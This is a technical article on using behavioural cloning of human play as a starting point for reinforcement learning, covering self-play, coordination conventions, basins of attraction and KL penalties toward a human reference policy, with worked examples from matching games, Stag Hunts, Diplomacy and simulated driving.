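# Behavioural Cloning of Human Play as a Starting Point for Reinforcement Learning

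## Cloned play, self-play and conventions

Researchers often start building a game-playing system with behavioural cloning, in which they train a neural network to copy moves from recorded human games. They then improve the network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it by trial and error to collect more reward. In this second stage, the network often plays against copies of itself. Whether the copying has a lasting effect on the finished system depends on the game. Driving, which is a game in the mathematical sense, is a simple case where it can.

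Suppose engineers train a group of self-driving cars together in a simulator, with a reward for reaching a destination, a penalty for collisions and no human data. The cars may all learn to keep left. They then avoid one another and earn high rewards, so the engineers see no sign of a fault during training, but one of these cars would crash in a country where people keep right. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) give this example in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. They also trained such agents in a small grid world, where some runs produced groups that kept left and others produced groups that kept right. A car that began as a copy of local drivers would already keep right when reinforcement learning started, and might well continue to do so.

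### Copying and reward

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, when another car approaches a junction, a driving policy might brake with probability 0.8 and drive on with probability 0.2. The usual notation is $\pi(a \mid o)$, the probability of action $a$ given the observation $o$. A neural network computes these probabilities, and training changes the network's parameters.

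Behavioural cloning is supervised training of a policy to predict recorded actions. The data are pairs of an observation and the action that a person took, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\phi) = -\sum_{(o,a)} \log \tau_\phi(a \mid o),$$

where $\tau_\phi$ is the policy with parameters $\phi$. A recorded action to which the policy gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the heaviest cost falls on a policy that all but rules out something people do. If 80 of 100 drivers braked at the same junction in the same circumstances, the loss is lowest when the policy brakes with probability 0.8.

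This training produces the cloned policy. It reproduces the mixture of habits in the data, including bad ones, because the loss has no term for winning or safety. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that clones play worse than the people they imitate in chess, Go and Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances. This is partly because errors compound. A small mistake takes the clone into a position that no person in the data reached, where it has few relevant examples to draw on, and its next mistake is larger.

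Reinforcement learning brings the missing goal. In its policy-gradient form, the learner acts, observes the total reward $R$ that follows, and moves its parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right].$$

The same logarithm appears in the cloning loss. Cloning raises the probability of every recorded human action with equal weight, while the policy gradient raises or lowers the probability of the learner's own actions according to the reward that followed. If braking at the junction led to a reward of +1 and driving on led to a collision and a reward of −1, braking becomes more likely, regardless of what human drivers do there.

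A learner can therefore move beyond its data, but it can only reinforce moves it tries. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that in a game with a huge number of possible moves, the learner may never try a good move that starts with too low a probability, so that probability never rises. This is one reason to begin from human play, separate from any need to play well with people.

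### Where any equilibrium will do, and where it won't

In a game with several players, the reward for an action depends on what the others do, so training needs other players. Self-play uses current or past copies of the learner. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic loop: choose a starting policy, have every player draw actions from it, update the policy using the resulting payoffs, and repeat. The opponents improve as fast as the learner does, and only computing time limits the number of games.

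In game theory, a best response is a policy that earns the most possible against given policies of the other players. If everyone else keeps right, keeping right is a best response. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing alone. Everyone keeping right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone keeping left. When self-play settles, it settles at an equilibrium, but it may not settle. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that simple self-play can cycle through policies in games with hidden information, such as poker, and in games that are not zero-sum. Some algorithms solve this problem in two-player zero-sum games by averaging the policy over many rounds.

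A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero, as when one player's win is the other's loss. Self-play is safe in two-player zero-sum games because every equilibrium policy guarantees its player a minimum average payoff against any opponent, and that minimum is the same for all of the player's equilibrium policies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each option with probability one third breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock. In general, let $v$ be the amount guaranteed to the first player. Any equilibrium policy for the first player secures an average of at least $v$, and any equilibrium policy for the second player holds the first player to an average of at most $v$. The first player therefore averages exactly $v$ when both use equilibrium policies, even if the policies come from different equilibria.

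So two programs from separate training runs, each at its own equilibrium, can play each other without either doing worse because their equilibria differ. It doesn't matter which equilibrium a run found or whether it resembles human play. Human data may save time in chess or Go, but in principle enough computing power can replace it. Real networks only approximate an equilibrium, so for them the guarantee is also approximate.

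The property disappears as soon as players have to match one another. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give the smallest possible example, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When two learners train separately through self-play, one may settle on *a* and the other on *b*. Each scores a perfect 1 in training, but they score 0 together. MacQueen and Wright measure this loss as vulnerability, the payoff a policy earns at its own equilibrium minus the worst it can earn against new partners. Here the vulnerability is 1, the full payoff available.

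Ge and colleagues use a three-player vote to show that self-play can also fail in a purely competitive game. Each player picks 0 or 1. If all agree, everyone gets nothing; otherwise the two in the majority get ½ each and the one in the minority loses 1. The payoffs always add up to zero. All picking 0 and all picking 1 are both equilibria, but a strategy from one fails against players following the other. A learner that arrived at "always 0" by self-play loses every round against two people who always pick 1. More self-play can't help, because the right choice depends entirely on who the other two players are, and self-play from scratch provides no information about them.

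The number of players alone is a poor guide to how well self-play will work. Programs built on self-play have beaten professionals at poker with more than two players, where no general guarantee applies. MacQueen and Wright offer a partial explanation. Some many-player games are close to a set of separate two-player contests, one for each pair of players. If the equilibria of the whole game are also nearly equilibria of each contest, self-play keeps much of the safety it has in two-player contests. Their experiments on Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, suggest that self-play there reaches policies for which this is roughly true. A game in which two players must agree on who attacks and who supports fits this description much less well.

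The philosopher David Lewis analysed a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Convention*, 2007). On his account, a convention perpetuates itself because nobody has reason to depart from it while the others conform. It is arbitrary in that a different pattern of behaviour would also have worked, as driving on the left would work in place of driving on the right.

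Research on game-playing systems has kept the core of Lewis's account but dropped his further conditions about what people expect and know of each other. Lerer and Peysakhovich define a convention as one of several equilibria in a coordination game, and these equilibria need not be equally good. They call two conventions incompatible if combining one player's policy from the first with everyone else's from the second does not give an equilibrium.

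### Three uses of human data

If self-play alone cannot reveal which convention people follow, that information has to come from people. It can enter an agent's design in three places, and "trained with human data" can refer to any of them. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) trained Diplomacy agents of each kind on the same network architecture, which makes the distinction easy to see.

Human data can supply the learner's starting parameters, a method called initialisation. Researchers copy the cloned network into the learner and begin reinforcement learning from there, as Bakhtin and colleagues did with their agent DNVI. During training, nothing pulls the learner back towards human play. If it still plays like people at the end, either the reward happened to favour human-like play or it gave the learner no reason to change.

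Human data can also supply a reference policy, a frozen copy of the cloned policy to which training compares the learner throughout. (Some papers call it the anchor.) The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\tau(a \mid o)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the learner $\pi$ and the reference $\tau$ agree. If the reference brakes with probability 0.8 and the learner with probability 0.2, the divergence is about 0.83. The learner maximises its reward minus a KL penalty, which is λ times this divergence. With λ at 0.1, changing the braking probability from 0.8 to 0.2 is worthwhile only if it adds more than 0.083 to the reward. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, and at very large λ the learner is almost identical to the clone. Diplodocus,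 which Bakhtin and colleagues entered in a tournament with people, uses a penalty of this form.

The order of the two policies in the formula affects which differences from the reference are penalised most. In the order above, the penalty is severe when the learner does something the reference almost never does. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), which trains simulated cars, uses the reverse order, so the penalty is severe when the learner stops doing something the reference does fairly often. A car that always brakes at the junction above gets a penalty of only 0.22 in the first order but an infinite one in the second, because it never takes an action that one driver in five takes.

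Their study also uses a reference with no human start. The learner began from random parameters, so any similarity to human drivers came from the reward, the simulated roads or the penalty. Many other systems combine a cloned start with a penalty, which makes it hard to tell from a good result how much the start contributed.

Lerer and Peysakhovich use a method closely related to the KL penalty. They keep adding the cloning loss to the reinforcement-learning objective rather than keeping a frozen reference policy. The cloning loss applies only to situations in the recorded data, while a KL penalty applies to any situation the learner reaches. However, the reference policy can only extrapolate in situations that no person reached.

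The remaining use of a cloned policy is as a simulated partner, which plays the other seats while the learner looks for a best response to it. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a third agent, BRBot, this way. In each game, one player pursued only reward while the other six played almost exactly like the clone. Such a learner has to do well among people but doesn't have to play like them. Because it trains with copies of people, though, it can come to depend on blunders that the clone makes and real players don't.

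Recorded partners have a similar limit, because they repeat their logged behaviour and never react to the learner. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars among replayed human traffic, the cars caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of test scenarios with such traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenarios with copies of themselves.

### Two meanings of "human-like"

Claims that a system is human-like rest on one of two kinds of measurement. The first is how well the policy predicts what people do. In board games, the usual measure is human-move prediction accuracy, which is how often the policy's most probable action matches the one a person chose in games held out from training. The second is how well the policy scores when it plays with people or stand-ins for them. In Diplomacy, researchers often seat one agent with six copies of another that imitates human play. The single agent's result is called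 its 1-vs-6 score, and an agent only as strong as the other six would be expected to score one seventh, about 14.3%.

A policy's accuracy at predicting human moves could be a poor guide to how good a partner it is. In a hypothetical game of 100 moves, 95 need no coordination and 5 must match the partner's convention exactly. A policy that copies people on the 95 but follows a different convention on the 5 has a prediction accuracy of 95% and ruins every game. A strong player may avoid many of the weak moves that people make, and so predict their moves rather badly, but still be an excellent partner.

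In the driving study, the most realistic policy caused more collisions than a less realistic one. Cornelisse and colleagues scored each policy for realism, meaning how closely the statistics of its motion match those of logged human driving, and separately counted the collisions it caused among replayed human traffic. SMART, an imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving, had the highest realism score, 0.755, but was at fault in 1.6% of scenarios. Self-play with a reference cloned from 30 minutes of human driving scored 0.725 and was at fault in 0.7%. Self-play with no human data scored 0.680 and had the highest at-fault rate, 2.1%.

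The system that moved most like a person did not fit in best with other drivers. The replayed cars used to test this cannot brake or swerve for a newcomer as people would, but that limitation is unlikely to account for a difference of more than two to one. For most purposes, a system's score alongside people matters most. Its accuracy at predicting human behaviour is easier to measure, but can be a misleading guide to that score.

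A clone trained to predict human moves can misrepresent human play even before any reinforcement learning begins. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) tests plain clones in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give hints about cards that their partners cannot see. A clone trained on 1,700 human games kept the frequent conventions, which machine-trained players also use. It did not learn the rarer habits that set people apart, such as how they refer to a card indirectly, so later training would have no such habits to preserve. Clones trained on much larger collections of games may do better, but the test does not cover them.

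The clone picked up both errors and conventions from human play. Reinforcement learning ought to remove the errors, but the conventions should stay if people are to play with the resulting agent. The reward in self-play does not distinguish errors from conventions.

A human convention may persist in self-play on its own, because when all the other copies of the policy keep right, each copy does best by keeping right too. This requires the starting policy to lie in the convention's basin of attraction, which is the set of starting policies from which a given learning rule converges to that equilibrium. For example, if ten cars each adapt to the majority, all ten end up keeping right when seven start that way, but keeping left when only three do.

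The opposite outcome is drift, in which the learner moves away from human conventions during reinforcement learning. In Hanabi experiments for the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), a policy trained without any penalty coordinated poorly with agents that had stayed closer to human conventions. Cloned behaviour can also disappear when the reward doesn't favour changing it, which is called forgetting. The network uses the same parameters in every situation, so updates made in one situation can spoil its behaviour in another that the learner isn't currently encountering.

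## Theory: how a starting policy selects a convention, and what a penalty adds

A two-player, two-action game is small enough to solve by hand, yet it shows how a starting policy can select a convention. It also separates the effect of the starting policy from that of a KL penalty, which is hard to do in the many large training runs that use both.

### A matching game

Take MacQueen and Wright's matching game, in which two players each earn 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise. Call the actions A and B, and suppose that people play A. The learner plays A with probability

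$$p = \sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}},$$

where $\theta$ is its only parameter, and its partner plays A with probability $q$. They match when both play A or both play B, so the learner's expected reward is

$$J = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

An ordinary policy-gradient learner treats its partner's behaviour as fixed when it works out how to change its own. For a fixed $q$, $J$ changes with $p$ at the rate $q - (1-q) = 2q-1$. The probability $p$ changes with $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. The gradient is the product of the two:

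$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

In self-play the partner is a copy of the learner, so $q = p$ at every step. The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive whenever $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the direction of learning depends only on whether $p$ is above one half. A clone that plays A 60% of the time has a gradient of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, so its probability of playing A rises. Its copy's probability rises too, which makes A more rewarding, and both eventually reach $p = 1$. A clone that plays A 40% of the time has a gradient of −0.048 and ends at $p = 0$. It then scores perfectly with its copies but gets no reward when it plays with people.

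The boundary between the two basins of attraction is therefore at one half. A clone can be a poor copy of people and still lead to their convention, because self-play strengthens whichever convention the clone starts out favouring. If the two players have separate parameters and equal learning rates, the boundary is the line $p + q = 1$. A learner that starts at 0.9 can then move a partner that starts at 0.2 to its own convention, but not one that starts at 0.05.

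This calculation uses exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from sampled games. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for sampled gradients in a very broad class of games. Call an equilibrium stable if, from any nearby policy, the players' gradients point back towards it. Policy gradient that starts close enough to a stable equilibrium converges to it with a probability as near to 1 as desired, provided the steps are small enough. The probability generally stays below 1 because an unlucky run of samples can carry the learner out of the basin, the region from which the gradients lead to that equilibrium, and it may not return. A clone at 51% is much more at risk of this than one at 95%. The proof covers policies with a separate entry for every state, and the paper leaves neural networks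 to later work.

### A hunt with a safe alternative

The boundary was at one half only because the two conventions were equally good and equally risky. Suppose instead that each player can hunt or stay safe. If both hunt, each earns 4. A player who hunts alone earns 0, and a player who stays safe earns 3 regardless of the partner. Game theorists call games of this type Stag Hunts. With $p$ and $q$ now the probabilities of hunting,

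$$J = 4pq + 3(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = p(1-p)(4q-3).$$

In self-play the gradient changes sign at $p = 0.75$. If the human convention is to hunt, a clone that hunts 80% of the time has a gradient of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032, and training strengthens the convention until the learner always hunts. A clone that hunts 70% of the time has a gradient of 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.042, so training removes hunting altogether. A researcher comparing the two clones with human data might think them about equally good, because both hunt most of the time.

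The final training score would not necessarily show the failure either, because both clones finish with a higher average reward than they started with. The 80% clone's reward rises from 3.16 to 4. The 70% clone's reward starts at 2.86, falls to about 2.44 as uncoordinated hunting becomes more common, and then recovers to 3.

Whether the second run did any harm depends on how often people hunt. If they hunt 70% of the time, as the clone does, hunting with them earns 2.8 on average and staying safe earns 3, so the learner is right to stay safe. But if people hunt 90% of the time and the clone hunts only 70%, hunting with people would earn 3.6, and the learner loses 0.6 on average by staying safe. Cloning errors matter most when they change which action is the best response.

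The boundary also depends on the learning rule. If each player received the total reward of both players, the gradient would be $p(1-p)(8q-3)$ and the boundary would fall to 0.375, because each learner would count the benefit of its hunting to its partner. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, measured a similar effect in a Stag Hunt by starting two learners from 441 combinations of hunting probabilities. With ordinary policy gradient, 27.0% of the combinations led to joint hunting. Adding a correction for how a learner's behaviour changes its partner's next updates raised the share to 42.6%. The additional combinations lay along the old boundary, and every combination that had led to joint hunting before the correction still did.

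Even the learning rate can affect the size of an equilibrium's basin. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) analyses a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and proves that gradual updates can enlarge one equilibrium's basin compared with immediate ones. Whether a clone "lies in the basin" of a human convention therefore depends on the algorithm and its settings.

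### When recorded actions enlarge a basin

Human data cover only some of the many situations in a real game. Copying people in just those situations may not help, since a policy that is partly human and partly arbitrary might coordinate with nobody. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a theorem about when it helps.

They study best-response dynamics, a simpler learning rule than policy gradient. Two players take turns replacing their whole policy with a best response to the other's current one. Each policy is pure, meaning it chooses one action in each state. To use human data, they start with a random policy and overwrite its action in every recorded state with the action people took there. The data are not used again. They call this procedure observationally initialised best-response dynamics.

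The theorem uses a definition of when one policy is at least as close to a convention as another. Let $H$ be the human convention. A policy $\pi$ is at least as close to $H$ as $\pi'$, written $\pi \succsim_H \pi'$, if in every state $\pi$ either does the same as $\pi'$ or does what $H$ prescribes. Replacing any of a policy's actions with the ones $H$ prescribes therefore produces a policy at least as close to $H$ as the original.

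The main condition on the game is Markov strategic complements. It requires, for every equilibrium $H$ and each player $i$, that

$$\pi_i \succsim_{H_i} \pi_i' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad BR(\pi_i) \succsim_{H_{-i}} BR(\pi_i'),$$

where $BR$ is the other player's best response and $H_{-i}$ is that other player's part of the convention. In words, if my partner moves closer to a convention, my best response must not move away from it.

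Suppose a route has three junctions, and changing sides between them reduces the reward so much that a driver does best to stay on whichever side the partner uses at most junctions. If the partner keeps right at only one junction, the best response is to keep left at all three. If one recorded human action then changes the partner to keeping right at a second junction, the best response becomes keeping right at all three. Both drivers then keep right everywhere, including at a junction for which there were no data.

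The proof has two steps. The first shows that human data can't remove a starting policy from the basin of $H$. Suppose a starting policy reaches $H$ after some number of best responses. The overwritten version of that policy begins at least as close to $H$, and the condition on the game preserves that ordering through every round. When the original reaches $H$, the overwritten version must be at least as close to $H$ as $H$ itself, so it has also reached $H$.

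The second step shows that some data enlarge the basin. Suppose we take a starting policy outside the basin and replace its actions with those of $H$, one state at a time. After the last replacement the policy is $H$, which is in the basin, so some replacement must have moved the policy from outside to inside. If the data include the state where this happened, the policy just before that replacement now leads to $H$ as well. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, say informally that a single data point may help and can never hurt.

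The theorem guarantees that the basin grows, but it does not estimate by how much or how many observations a game needs. It assumes two players, incompatible equilibria in pure policies, exact best responses, a fixed rule for breaking ties, and dynamics that always converge. It also assumes that every recorded action comes from the same equilibrium, which may not be true of a mixed collection of human games.

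The condition on the game can also fail. Suppose the human convention is to keep right, and a partner who always kept left starts keeping right at one of two junctions. If the partner is now so unpredictable that the best response changes from "left" to "stop", that response is no closer to the human convention. Following a convention only some of the time can therefore be worse than never following it, when partners react to inconsistency by giving up on coordination.

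The theorem also does not cover keeping the supervised loss throughout training, as Tucker and colleagues point out. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this in their experiments because fitting a neural network to one recorded action alters its behaviour in other states, for better or worse, whereas overwriting one entry in a table of states and actions leaves the rest unchanged.

### Why a start adds no equilibria

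A drawback of keeping human data in the training objective is that this permanent constraint changes the game the learners are solving, and the new game may have equilibria that the original lacked. Using the data only to initialise the policy changes where learning begins but not the rewards or the update rule, so the set of equilibria stays the same.

Lerer and Peysakhovich show this with five agents who each choose A or B and earn 1 for every other agent who makes the same choice. All choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is all choosing B. Suppose one agent is forced always to choose A because people were observed doing so. If the other four choose B, each of them earns 3 and would earn only 1 by switching to A, so the group can settle on this outcome. It is not an equilibrium in the original game, because the agent choosing A earns 0 and could earn 4 by switching to B.

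If the same agent only starts with A, it switches at its first update and the group ends at B. Initialisation avoids a false equilibrium here but does not produce the human convention, because one agent in five is too few to put the group in that convention's basin of attraction.

### Why rare actions stay rare

Basins explain which way training moves, but a start also affects how fast. Neural-network policies usually compute a score $\theta_a$, called a logit, for each action and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

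$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}.$$

Let $Q(a)$ be the expected reward after action $a$, and let $V = \sum_b \pi(b)Q(b)$ be the policy's average. Raising $\theta_a$ raises $\pi(a)$ at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ and lowers every other $\pi(b)$ at the rate $\pi(a)\pi(b)$. Adding up the effects on $V$ gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,\bigl(Q(a) - V\bigr).$$

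The term in brackets is called the advantage. An action's logit rises if the action is better than average, in proportion to how often the policy already takes it. In the two-action matching game, the advantage of A is $(1-p)(2q-1)$, and multiplying this by $p$ gives the earlier gradient.

Cloning assigns very low probabilities to actions that people never take, so those probabilities rise slowly during reinforcement learning even if the actions are excellent. Suppose a single learner has two actions and one parameter, as before, and the action that starts out rarer always earns 1 more than the other. With a learning rate of 1, the better action needs about 110 updates to rise from a probability of 0.01 to one half, and about 1,000 to get there from 0.001. The number of updates is roughly inversely proportional to the starting probability.

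Small differences between starting policies can also have large effects when there are more than two actions. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tested three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, exact policy gradient came close to the best policy within 100 iterations. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the learner was stuck for more than 7,000. In the slow case, the formula gives an initial growth rate of about 0.0085 for the best action's logit and about 0.038 for the second-best's, so the second-best action takes over. The best action is then rare and only slightly better than average, so its probability grows slowly.

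*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out that sampling a rare action moves its logit further than sampling a common one does. Such samples are infrequent enough that the average movement is still small, but a lucky one can speed up learning considerably.

Other algorithms shorten the wait. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that the natural gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities, leads to the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. Under that equation, an action's probability grows at a proportional rate equal to its advantage, however rare the action is. In the two-action example, starting at a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01 makes the wait only 1.5 times as long. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) give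 more weight to actions that are both better than average and surprising, and prove that this speeds up escape from a policy concentrated on the wrong action. They also construct a case with parameters shared across situations in which the method fails. A clone's slowness to adopt rare actions therefore depends partly on the optimiser, and changing the optimiser could reduce it.

If an unfamiliar action needs a partner's cooperation, training may suppress it rather than just learn it slowly. Suppose the matching game has a third action, C, which gives a reward of 2 if both players choose it. The clone plays A with probability 0.95, B with 0.049 and C with 0.001. Choosing C then yields an average reward of only 0.002, compared with about 0.90 for the policy as a whole. C therefore has a negative advantage, and training makes it rarer, although both players would do better if they switched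 to it together. Faster optimisation wouldn't help, because C lies in a different basin of attraction.

### What training does to human habits

In the gradient formula, the effect of training on each habit in a cloned policy depends on the habit's advantage. Some habits, such as keeping right, are shared with partners, so anyone who departs from them alone loses reward. The conventional action then has a positive advantage and training strengthens it, so a learner that starts out taking it 95% of the time moves towards 100%. No penalty is needed to preserve such a habit as long as the cloned policy starts in the convention's basin of attraction.

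Other habits have no effect on the score. For example, when two equally short routes lead to the same place, people may take the left one 90% of the time. Both routes have an advantage of zero, so on average the reward neither preserves nor removes the preference. Noise in the updates or forgetting can still shift it, and the reward will not restore it.

Training removes habits that lose reward. A blunder, for example, has a negative advantage, and its probability falls fastest while it is common. Researchers usually want this, but training also removes a courtesy that uses up a move and gains nothing when the other players are copies of the learner.

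Whether a habit is enforced or lowers reward depends on the partners in training. Hunting is enforced among copies of the clone that hunts 80% of the time, but it lowers reward among copies of the clone that hunts 70% of the time. Similarly, people may retaliate against a player who breaks a truce. If the clone has not learned to retaliate, breaking truces increases reward in self-play, and training will remove the habit of keeping them, even though real partners would have enforced it.

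In games with many states, the gradient for an action in state $s$ is also multiplied by the share of time the policy spends in $s$ (*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, 2019). If self-play never reaches a situation, the reward therefore doesn't reinforce the convention for it, and the policy can forget that convention even if breaking it would be disastrous.

### What a penalty changes

A KL penalty acts on all these habits, including those that the reward ignores. For fixed values $Q(a)$, the learner chooses $\pi$ to maximise

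$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)},$$

where $\tau$ is the reference policy and the probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, no shift of probability from one action to another can help, so the derivative $Q(a) - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} - \lambda$ must be the same for every action. Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

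The learner starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with reward. A version of this formula is at the core of piKL, a search procedure that Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022 and that Bakhtin and colleagues extended for their Diplomacy agent Diplodocus. It is easiest to read as a statement about odds:

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\tau(a)}{\tau(b)}\,e^{(Q(a)-Q(b))/\lambda}.$$

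If two actions earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the learner keeps exactly the human odds between them. A preference for the left-hand route that doesn't affect reward therefore survives at any positive λ, at least at the exact solution. Habits that lower reward become rarer but don't disappear. Suppose people choose a blunder 20% of the time, and it earns 0.5 less than the only alternative. A stronger penalty preserves more of this error, with the learner making it about 0.2% of the time at λ = 0.1 and about 4.5% at λ = 0.3.

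The learner can still come to prefer an action that people almost never choose. If the action's reference probability is 0.001 and it earns 1 more than the alternative, the learner takes it about 96% of the time at λ = 0.1, but only 3% at λ = 0.3. An action with a reference probability of zero is never taken.

In a coordination game the values $Q(a)$ themselves depend on what the partner does, so the formula has to hold for both players at once. Return to the matching game and let the reference play A with probability 0.95. In self-play A earns $p$ and B earns $1-p$. Taking logarithms of the odds gives the condition for a point where learning can rest:

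$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{0.95}{0.05} + \frac{2p-1}{\lambda}.$$

The first term on the right is about 2.94 and always favours the human convention. The second favours whichever action the partner plays more often, and it shrinks as λ grows. Solving the equation numerically gives the following values of $p$:

| λ | Stable point near B | Boundary | Stable point near A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
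| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.31 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.3 | none | none | 0.998 |

At λ = 0.1 both conventions remain stable, but the human one has a larger basin. A learner that starts at 0.4 ends at A, whereas without a penalty it would end at B. One that starts at 0.2 still ends at B, even though the reference plays A 95% of the time. The stable point near B disappears at a λ of about 0.156, so at λ = 0.3 every start leads to the human convention.

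The penalty can rule out one convention only if the human data clearly favour the other. With a reference that plays A only 60% of the time, both conventions remain even at λ = 0.3.

It might seem that a strong enough penalty makes the start irrelevant, but in practice the two still work together. The gradient of the penalised objective is

$$p(1-p)\left[(2p-1) - \lambda\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right)\right],$$

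and the factor $p(1-p)$ slows recovery as well as discovery. At λ = 0.3, a learner that starts with a 0.001 probability of playing A needs roughly 600 updates, at a learning rate of 1, to reach one half. A learner that starts from the clone is at 0.95 already. Starting from the clone also allows a weaker penalty, which leaves more room to remove blunders.

The hunt shows a limit of combining a cloned starting policy with a penalty. When the learner starts as an exact copy of the reference, the two policies don't yet differ, so the penalty's gradient is zero and the first update follows the reward alone. A clone that hunts 70% of the time is below the boundary of 0.75, so it begins to hunt less, whatever the value of λ. A moderate penalty can even raise the boundary. At λ = 0.37, a reference that hunts 80% of the time lowers it to about 0.70, but one that hunts 70% of the time raises it to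 about 0.80. The penalty holds the learner to the clone's estimate of the convention, including its errors.

### Which reference, and for how long

Many reinforcement-learning systems use a penalty of this kind without any human data. They reward the policy for its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. This is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference policy that chooses every action equally often. The entropy reward is usually meant to encourage exploration, but it also affects which convention the policy learns.

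Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) show in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* that as the weight on exploration rises, a stable point and a boundary point can move together, meet and vanish, as happened to B above. This is called a saddle-node bifurcation. An earlier analysis, *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011), also found games with three rest points below a critical exploration rate and only one above it. For two-player, two-action games where both players prefer the same equilibrium, Leonardos and Piliouras show that the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that remains. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action does best against a partner who chooses at random.

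In the stag hunt, staying safe is risk-dominant because it earns 3 against a random partner, while hunting earns 2. With a reference that plays both actions equally often, the hunting equilibrium disappears once λ exceeds about 0.28. If exploration then falls back to zero, the players remain at the safe equilibrium because they are now in its basin of attraction. With a reference that hunts 95% of the time, the safe equilibrium disappears instead, once λ exceeds about 0.51. The game and the form of the penalty are the same in both cases, so the reference determines which convention survives.

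Two 2026 results treat this as a tool for designers. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) considers coordination games in which one function, the potential, tracks every player's incentives. Several equilibria may maximise the potential equally, and the choice of regulariser determines which of them the penalised solution is near.

Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, goes further and finds that the starting policy makes no difference. One of the test games was Kuhn poker, a three-card game with a continuous range of equilibria that differ in how often the first player bluffs with the jack. In all 20 runs where learners started at a bluffing rate of 0.05 with a reference at 0.30, they ended at 0.30. In all 20 runs with the two rates swapped, they ended at 0.05.

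This doesn't apply to conventions. Leal's games are two-player and zero-sum, and their equilibria form a connected set with equal value, so a learner can move between them without losing anything. In the matching game, the players often fail to match in the region between A and B. A weak penalty can't pull the learner across that region toward the reference, which is why a start at 0.2 still ended at B when λ was 0.1.

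A strong penalty can remove the barrier, and it need not be permanent. In the matching game, a designer could train at λ = 0.3 until the learner plays A 99.8% of the time and then lower λ to zero. The learner would stay at A because its probability of playing A would be far above one half. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest fading out their supervised loss to eliminate any false equilibria it has introduced. Shcherbinin and colleagues prove a local version of the idea for their own correction. A permanent correction can shift the resting point away from the original equilibrium, but if the correction fades after the learner has entered the right basin, ordinary policy gradient takes it to that equilibrium. In small neural-network tests, where the basins were unknown, switching the correction off at a fixed time worked badly, and none of 25 runs learned a cooperative cooking task.

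Fading out the penalty also stops it from preserving behaviour that the reward doesn't enforce. The learner may keep to the right side of the road indefinitely, while habits that don't affect its reward begin to drift as soon as λ reaches zero.

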